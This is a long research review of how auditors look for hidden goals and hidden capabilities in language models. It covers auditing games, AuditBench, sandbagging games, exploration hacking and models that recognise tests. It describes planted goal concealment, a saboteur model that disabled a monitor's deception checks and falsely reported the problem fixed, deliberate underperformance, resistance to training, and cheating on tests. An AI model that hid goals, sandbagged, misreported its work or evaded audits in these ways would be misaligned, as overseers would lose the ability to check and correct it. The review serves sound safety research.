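A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Applied to conversations, the formula gives a model that has completed 1,000 without a failure about a 0.1% chance of getting through the next million without one. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will last a million hours must essentially have believed in those odds before testing.

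*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisited this argument and found that it still held. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the software that checks the results is reliable, a doubt that also applies to AI judges.

Littlewood and Strigini also distinguished a low failure rate from the chance that a program has no faults. This distinction matters for hidden goals because a model without a hidden goal will never fail because of one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If such a goal would be detectable in one conversation in 1,000, 1,000 conversations with no sign of it lower that chance to 3.9%. If it would be detectable in one conversation in a million, the chance stays at almost exactly 10%.

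### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean trial alike, even though some may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that have not yet happened. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability and measure it by asking the question many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular dangerous answer.

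They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of questions tends to grow predictably with the size of the set. If p is the highest probability and n is the number of questions, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n. The method fits this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of questions.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. An auditor could predict this risk without having received any dangerous answers.

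Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the worst.

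Jones and colleagues also tried to forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a model. On average, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points. When no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecasts were off by 14 points. They caution that a model's choices on such questions might not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

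The experiments made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many questions as the test set contained, while the most popular models receive billions of requests. The method also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the questions people ask later, which is false if attackers adapt to the model or if the model recognises tests. The rule of three has the same limitation, and Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about ordinary software, whose reliability can vary considerably from one user to another.

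Even when the tests resemble use, the forecast depends on rare failures being more extreme versions of the near misses in the test set. A hidden goal might have no effect until the model gained access to the computers that train its successor. Ordinary questions would then produce no near misses, and the line through the ten worst questions would not predict the failure.

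## How well auditors find goals planted in test models

In an auditing game, a red team plants a goal in a model, keeps it secret while auditors investigate, and then grades their reports. Because the experimenters know the goal, they can directly measure how often auditors miss it.

### The hidden-objective game of 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, describes a game in which four teams examined a specially trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted goal was based on a weakness in chatbot training. Developers often use a second AI, called a reward model, which has learned to imitate human judgements. It scores the chatbot's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more common. A chatbot that knows about systematic mistakes in the reward model's scoring can exploit them. The red team invented 52 such mistakes. One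 was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette.

The red team first trained the model on documents that presented the 52 biases as real, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. This taught the model about the biases but did not make it exploit them, so the team then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model's answers readily revealed its goal of getting high scores. To make the audit harder, the team also trained it to conceal this goal, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise revealing it.

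The red team still had to show that it had planted a goal and not just 47 separate habits. It tested the model on the five biases it had held back and on new ones introduced during testing, and the model exploited those too. The only thing these behaviours share is the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so the best explanation is that the model was seeking high scores. The standard for judging whether auditors found the hidden goal therefore also rests on an inference, although the red team had much better evidence for it than auditors usually have.

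The auditors knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. Three of the four teams could search a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, every team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with the data succeeded and the fourth failed. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes.

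Auditors found some clues by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe, with the vague explanation that this added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own sycophancy, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10. Auditors also tried prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's response and letting the model continue. When they started with what looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes added that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But all three winning teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of documents about the biases. They could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

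The fastest route to the documents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components called features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The winning researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents about reward models. Anthropic later found that a method that didn't look inside the model worked equally well: searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. This worked because the sentence and the documents were both about AI misbehaviour.

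The autoencoder did have an advantage when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text found only other recipes, but autoencoder features related to reward-model biases were active while the model wrote the omelette recipe. Researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features helped cause the model to add chocolate.

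Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, but this does not show that a typical team has a 75% chance of doing so. All three relied on the same documents, and might all have failed without them. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and pointed out that real training data may not contain a small subset that explains what is wrong with a model. The fourth team may also have differed in skill, since one reader doubted that it was as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting past a model's safeguards. Even if the four teams had been a random sample of equally equipped auditors, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 19% to 99%, and would apply only to this one model.

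### What pooling many investigations adds

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that investigated the same model with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools. Single investigations found the goal 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

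If each investigation independently had a 13% chance of success, and someone could always recognise the right answer, four investigations would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43) and ten would succeed 75% of the time. Pooling many investigations helped a lot, but much less than these assumptions would predict. Some investigations may have followed the same wrong idea, or the combining agent may have failed to pick out a correct finding. The agent may also succeed less often on other models, because the researchers had used this game to develop it.

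Anthropic tested a different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, on ten models with planted behaviours. It found seven of the behaviours but produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the test could not measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

### Adding innocent models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They also included two innocent models. When a user asked one saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the problem was fixed.

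Petri, the automated tool described earlier, generated about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher had two hours to judge the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to establish low error rates. By the calculation behind the rule of three, finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%, and clearing both innocent models with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

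Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always recorded the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it left the sabotage out of its overall reports on the other two. Their average scores did not stand out either, because averaging hid the strongest evidence and even the innocent models misbehaved in scattered ways. The researcher caught both by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

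### A larger set of test models

*AuditBench* measures auditors' success at finding 14 behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and writing code that cheats on tests. Some of these are habits more than goals. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess. One version in each pair learned only to imitate evasive answers, while the other also learned from examples of confessions to avoid.

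An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation it submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The table gives some of the results.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
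| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. Without the helper, the agent often failed to use its tools. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have prompted the test model to continue raw text, it never did.

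The second technique helped expose models that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. When the agent had one of these models write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and noticed the favouritism.

Extra evidence could also make the agent worse. Agents that read Petri's summaries identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat. But they identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, compared with 60. They questioned the models about a third as often as the other agents, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Two auditors working separately, one with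 the summaries and one without, would probably catch more than a single auditor with all the evidence.

How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It averaged 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, and for those models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

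Some of the misses may have been scored wrongly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models, using versions based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. In the other six, the behaviour may have been too weak for an auditor's failure to find it to count as a miss. The main AuditBench results come from larger Llama models, which were held to the lower standard of showing their behaviours more often than the original Llama did, and all of them met it.

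### Reading a model's internal activity

AuditBench also included five white-box tools. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Each tool turns numbers into something an auditor can interpret, but can also suggest a problem that isn't there.

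With a sparse autoencoder, the agent gets a list of labelled active features and must decide which are suspicious. For one AuditBench model that criticised AI regulation, features about AI governance led the agent to question the model on policy, which raised its successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 investigations. But features also respond to the prompt, so a question about concerning behaviour would probably activate features for it even in a model with no planted goal.

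The logit lens takes the activity partway through a model and converts it into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. An auditor looks for words that don't belong in the conversation. Some will seem relevant by chance. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by checking whether readings from a model with one planted behaviour appeared to reveal a different one that it didn't have. The planted behaviours often scored no higher than the absent ones.

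Steering means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity while it responds. For example, researchers can compare the activity behind honest and dishonest answers and add the difference to try to make the model confess. In *AuditBench*, models steered this way often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, the agent wasted time on false leads, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes an activation oracle as a language model trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it. An auditor can ask the oracle directly whether the model is hiding something, but a leading question may produce a false answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles'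 scores by about 10%. One oracle confidently explained a model's answer with an invented reason unrelated to the conversation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a method that avoids asking questions. It trains one language model to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to know the right description in advance. The descriptions still contain invented details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

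Agents using the method on the model from the 2025 game could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that referred to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

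Agents that could search only the early training data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The invented documents were in the early data, but agents with access to both assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched the later data. Auditors who share this assumption could all miss the same evidence, even if the developer gave them full access.

In an online discussion of *AuditBench*, one researcher was surprised that the white-box tools did so badly. The training against confession targeted only questioning and prefilling, so tools that read internal activity should have had an advantage. The researcher took the poor results as evidence against relying on such tools in audits. Another replied that the results count mainly against the current tools, because researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

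### Do planted goals resemble natural ones?

Most of these games gave auditors help they would not have in a real audit. The auditors usually knew the model had something to find, and in 2025 they were also told one of the symptoms. They never had to decide when to stop looking and issue an all-clear. Adding models with no planted goal, as Treutlein and colleagues did, deals with this problem fairly well, although auditors would need many more of them.

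The traces that planting leaves behind are harder to deal with. When researchers gave the model from the 2025 game an empty prompt, it mentioned reward-model biases 2.4% of the time. One of the researchers explained in the discussion of Anthropic's game that this was an artefact of the training, and that the rate would be about zero if the invented documents had been mixed into the model's original training data. In AuditBench, before the models were trained not to confess, those that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those that had learned from conversations.

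Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects whether a planted behaviour can be found. They planted three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time with the most realistic method, which worked the behaviour into the data from one stage of the model's original training. The models were very small, but the result suggests that a high success rate may partly reflect a training method that makes behaviours easy to find.

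However, more realistic models are sometimes easier to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's other abilities. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski's models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge. In October 2026 they released a new set of test models with three biases in medical reasoning: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because a patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment because a patient is young, and giving low doses to Asian patients. Measures of how closely these models resembled the original also helped predict whether an auditing agent would find the bias. A natural goal in an undamaged model might therefore be easier to find than some planted ones.

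The most direct comparison with natural behaviour comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

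A second agent then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and Fraser-Taliente's method did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted behaviour often shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as reward models in a discussion of recipes. The natural behaviours had causes in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never indicated that one led to the other.

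This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use success rates from auditing games, but the experiment did not test hidden goals. A model with a hidden goal of getting high scores might represent that goal even in unrelated conversations, whether or not someone had planted it, and the tools might then detect it. The tools have already helped investigators with a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions obtained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led investigators to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated but the responses had not. Karvonen and colleagues reply that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

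Natural goals may also be less unified than planted ones. In the 2025 game, one motive explained all 52 behaviours, so the red team could say exactly what counted as a correct answer. If ordinary training left a model with several weak tendencies, there might be no single cause to find.

Researchers who build these games mostly accept the objection. *AuditBench* recommends testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which will best resemble future models. Szablewski and colleagues give similar advice and suggest including models that learned a behaviour from another model's outputs, because these are easy to make and hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues defend artificial tests. They argue that auditors most need these tools where nobody can check the answer, and that a tool is unlikely to deserve trust there if it fails where the answer is known.

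The value of an all-clear can depend heavily on the choice of test models. The best AuditBench tool missed 42% of planted behaviours, while the average miss rate for the hardest group of test models was 78%. Suppose we count each miss as an all-clear and assume a false-alarm rate of 10%, since AuditBench did not measure one. Three conditionally independent all-clears would then reduce the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 1.1% at the 42% miss rate, but only to 6.7% at the 78% rate.

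## How well auditors find hidden capabilities

Capabilities are easier to audit than goals in one respect, because auditors can score them. Every score is a lower bound on what the model can do, since an auditor can try only some of the possible prompts, tools and training methods. A model that solves 60% of a set of problems with one combination might solve more with another.

This makes results from several auditors easy to combine. If two auditors get a score of 40% from a model and a third gets 70%, the lower bound is 70%. The agreement between the first two auditors is not evidence against the third result, because both may have used the same weak prompts.

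A model's successes are evidence of a capability only if they are genuine. METR estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate would have been 3 hours and 50 minutes if METR had counted runs in which the model cheated as successes.

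### Raising the lower bound

The simplest way to raise the bound is to let the model use more tokens. AISI estimated that the best models complete cybersecurity tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Letting the models submit one answer after another improved scores on every benchmark where they studied it. Larger budgets helped a lot in mathematics and cybersecurity, but on a set of medical questions every model levelled off within the usual budget. Newer models usually gained the most from extra tokens, so a fixed budget is most likely to underestimate the models that auditors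 are most worried about.

Larger token budgets soon become expensive. On cybersecurity tasks, the AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added three points, an auditor would need about a thousand times as many tokens to gain 30 points.

Auditors can also try to bring out hidden abilities with better prompts or fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. To compare these methods, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues created such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). These models perform well only if the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that a model has an ability, then test whether a method can bring it out without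 the password.

Simple prompts often failed to reveal hidden abilities, but fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations worked well. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various answers and training reinforces the successful ones, also largely worked. In their conference slides, Greenblatt and colleagues called these results moderate evidence that sandbagging would fail on tasks with good demonstrations, and weaker evidence for tasks where people can judge answers but not demonstrate good ones. A real model might never show the hidden ability during training, so reinforcement learning would have no successful answers to reinforce.

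### The sandbagging game

The experiments with password-locked models tested whether researchers could recover an ability they knew was there. An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied this harder problem with two teams of three or four people. In the final game, the red team prepared five models. It had trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to look weaker than they were on some tests. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had no such training.

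The red team had to prove that each sandbagger could score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test. It also had to show that training had not lowered any benign model's score by more than 5 points on the tests in the game. To provoke false alarms, it gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

The auditors received the models and their scores on tests of reasoning, coding, science, cybersecurity and tic-tac-toe. They could compare each model with a weaker one they knew to be innocent, but not with the other four. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to all three innocent models. A referee also had to rate their evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

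In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but they could not train the models. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 demonstrations per test. Nobody told them their results between the phases. The table gives the overall probabilities of sandbagging they assigned.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
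|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Someone who cleared all five without testing them would have been right about three. In phase one, the auditors flagged all three models that were not sandbagging and declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. They had probably exaggerated their confidence, since the rules rewarded extreme probabilities.

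In phase one, the auditors flagged half of the sandbaggers and all of the innocent models. Taken literally, these results give an alarm a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which would make it evidence that a model was innocent. Five models are far too few to estimate this ratio, and the red team had designed some of them to be confusing. Even so, these auditors had a serious problem with false alarms, which most of the games with planted goals could not measure.

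### Why innocent models looked guilty

The auditors expected to find sandbagging, and ordinary incompetence can look much like it. Yew was a copy of the weak model, which the auditors already knew was not sandbagging, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The auditors were still suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on science questions as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half.

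Prompting was just as misleading. The auditors tried many prompts, including some that should not have helped an innocent model, such as Bible verses. They reasoned that a large improvement would suggest a hidden ability. But innocent models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, and different models responded to different prompts, so the innocent comparison model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

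Probes for deception did better. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, and the auditors would have made better predictions if they had relied more on the probes. But the auditors had some reason for caution, because double negatives also caused high readings. They could not find a way to correct for this, and they could not tell whether the probes were detecting deception or something else.

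The auditors got their best evidence by training a model repeatedly on one transcript of a correct solution, then measuring how much its score on that test improved. They did this for every model except Yew, which they had no time to train. Cedar improved so much across several tests that they became confident it was sandbagging. Maple's results made them less suspicious of it.

The auditors missed Oak because it underperformed only on the cybersecurity test, and they ran out of time to train it on an example from that test. They trained it on examples from two other tests, but its cybersecurity score did not improve, so they lowered their estimate. After the game, the researchers found that a single cybersecurity demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, which meant that one demonstration per test was enough to restore full performance in both sandbaggers.

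The auditors did better in an earlier trial game. In 40 person-hours, they caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The red team had made only a token effort to fool them, so an audit's success may depend heavily on how hard someone has tried to defeat it.

Taylor and colleagues warn that two games with ten models and one auditing team cannot give error rates or quantitative guarantees. Both sandbagging models in the final game were versions of the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Because the red team trained the models directly to underperform, they never had to reason about when to fail. A model that did might reveal its sandbagging in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt when auditors tried to draw out its abilities.

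### Removing underperformance or detecting it

Suppose a model scores 40% on a cybersecurity test and 70% after an auditor trains it on one demonstration. The auditor can certify that the model solves at least 70% of these tasks after light training. This is true whether the model was hiding its ability, misunderstood the format or learned something from the demonstration.

To certify that the model was sandbagging, the auditor would have to rule out the other two explanations. Demonstrations sometimes raised innocent models' scores too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it, and the innocent comparison model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Even a large gain is hard to interpret. Oak gained 35 points, though it had been hiding only 13. In tic-tac-toe, most models became nearly perfect after one demonstration because their opponent always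 played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves.

Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers focus on removing underperformance. That is enough to decide what safeguards a model needs, since those depend on what it can do. It also corrects for poor testing, which is probably more common than sandbagging. However, the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. An auditor who trains away the underperformance and reports only the new score might leave out the most worrying finding, that the model may have underperformed deliberately.

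Psychologists have a test for deliberate failure that requires no training. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score near chance. Someone who scores well below chance probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser has about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer right. But when researchers told small language models to do badly, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A capable model could also avoid detection by scoring at chance or slightly above it.

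After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the models' weights, since this might disrupt whatever was making them underperform. A model's best score with noise was on average 9% higher than its normal score on tasks where it was sandbagging, and 4% higher on tasks where it was performing well. The difference was too inconsistent to identify sandbaggers.

### Models that resist training

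Reinforcement learning rewards only the answers a model tries, so it may fail to bring out an ability the model has if the model never tries a good answer during training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether models could resist training in this way. They trained models to underperform on biology questions and on coding tasks relevant to AI research, then tried to restore the abilities with reinforcement learning.

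Some of the models resisted successfully while still doing well on other tasks. An auditor who saw their scores stay flat might have concluded that they had reached their limit. Fine-tuning on correct examples recovered the abilities after only about 10 training steps for the biology questions and 100 for the coding tasks. An AI monitor could also distinguish these models from ones that were really less capable.

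These results are encouraging for tasks that people can demonstrate. But Jang and colleagues point out that good examples may not exist for the abilities that matter most. If a model can do something dangerous that no person knows how to do, nobody can write the demonstration, and the auditor may have to use reinforcement learning, which these models resisted. Researchers could try examples from weaker models or easier tasks, but Oak shows that training on one task may not reveal an ability on another.

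The researchers had trained this resistance into the model, and it is less clear whether a model would develop it otherwise. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training. The models seemed able to work out how to hold back but were less inclined to do it.

Training might also fail to reveal a capability that the model isn't hiding. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a model may do a task better in its own way than by copying people. On one set of AI research problems, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent on human demonstrations might make it worse at the task, and the auditor would then underestimate its ability.

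### When can an auditor set an upper bound?

To certify that a model cannot do something dangerous, auditors need an upper bound on its abilities. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the standard argument for one. A red team chooses test tasks that the model would have to be able to do to cause the harm. The argument requires that the model fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, and that there be good reason to think fine-tuning reliably brings out this kind of ability.

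That last condition is the hardest to meet. Redwood Research divides it into three assumptions: a model that would sandbag on the final test also sandbags on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty is enough to change its behaviour. Suppose an auditor has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the others. If the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, the training will never penalise that underperformance. The sandbagging game showed that training can work when the first assumption holds, as it did for Cedar, and can fail when the assumption does not hold.

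Auditors could support an upper bound on a model's capabilities with other evidence, such as the amount of computing used to train it. If many models trained with similar amounts cannot do something, another one probably can't either. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tries to estimate the best performance developers can reliably get from a given amount of computing, though it notes that scores vary substantially even among models trained with similar amounts.

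The computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026). After two years, a developer would need a ninth of the original amount at the slower rate and 1/3,600 at the faster one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a developer can also improve a finished model by using more computing each time it answers or by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training.

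*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) partly supports these bounds. It finds that better algorithms have helped the largest developers much more than small ones, whose gains from algorithms have been closer to those from better hardware. A bound based on computing power might therefore last longer for a small developer's model, unless the developer trained it on a stronger model's outputs. The bound would be least reliable for frontier models, which most need auditing.

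METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied instead on the trend across similar models. METR combined a high estimate of the model's time horizon with a fast rate of growth, allowed for OpenAI having similar models in-house before the release, and calculated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for the catastrophes it was considering. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists later evaluations, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but the earlier report is useful because it sets out the argument for an upper bound explicitly.

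METR acknowledged that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend. Trends in cybersecurity have already proved hard to rely on. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. An auditor using the newer estimate would expect horizons to grow 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper when tests allowed 50 million tokens per task rather than 2.5 million.

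A comparison with earlier models might also expose sandbagging, because a model that suddenly started to hide its abilities would probably fall below the trend. But if successive models all hid a similar share of their ability, the trend would look smooth and the forecast would be too low. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning, but called its evidence weak. It also relied on, but had not verified, OpenAI's assurances that nobody had suppressed the relevant abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

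A safety margin can allow for some of these errors. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests setting capability thresholds low enough that a model would trigger extra precautions well before it became dangerous. METR had a further margin because AI agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on software benchmarks.

It is hard to set the margin because it has to cover the improvement that better elicitation would bring, which the auditor does not know. AISI's larger token budget increased the estimated time horizon sevenfold, but with only the smaller budget's results, a twofold margin might have seemed generous. The right margin also varies between models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, although METR let it use 32 million, so a sevenfold margin for token budgets would probably have been excessive.

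An upper bound also needs an expiry date, because prompting and training methods improve. Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as they do, and strengthening safeguards if the results get worse. This works only while the developer controls the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model if a new test shows that the bound was wrong, so the bound has to allow for any methods that outsiders might later invent.

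Even for models that stay on a developer's servers, upper bounds on what a model can do will become harder to defend as capabilities grow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety arguments would depend on models being incapable of serious harm, but that this was unlikely to remain the main argument in the long run. If a model can already do most of a dangerous task, there is little room for a safety margin, and more testing cannot restore it.

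## What changes when the model recognises the test

The methods described so far assume that a model behaves in an audit much as it does elsewhere. If a model can recognise an audit and behaves better when it does, careful and honest auditors can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

Suppose a model has a hidden goal and behaves well whenever it suspects a test. An auditor writes a scenario in which the model could apparently pursue its goal unobserved, but some detail, such as a conveniently placed password, makes the scenario look staged. The model behaves well, an AI judge correctly grades the transcript as clean, and the auditor issues an all-clear. A second auditor uses different scenarios and a different judge, but other details make these scenarios look staged too, and the model behaves well again. Neither auditor has misread any evidence, so they would not discover the problem by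 checking each other's work.

Adding more auditors does not help detect models that recognise every test and always behave well in it, because every auditor misses them. Suppose that half of the 100 models with a hidden goal in the running example are like this, and that each auditor independently misses 40% of the other half. Three all-clears would then lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 7.5%, instead of to 1.0%. After ten all-clears it would be 13.7%, higher than before the audits, because the models that recognise tests never set off an alarm and models without a hidden goal sometimes do.

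### Recognising a test, saying so and acting differently

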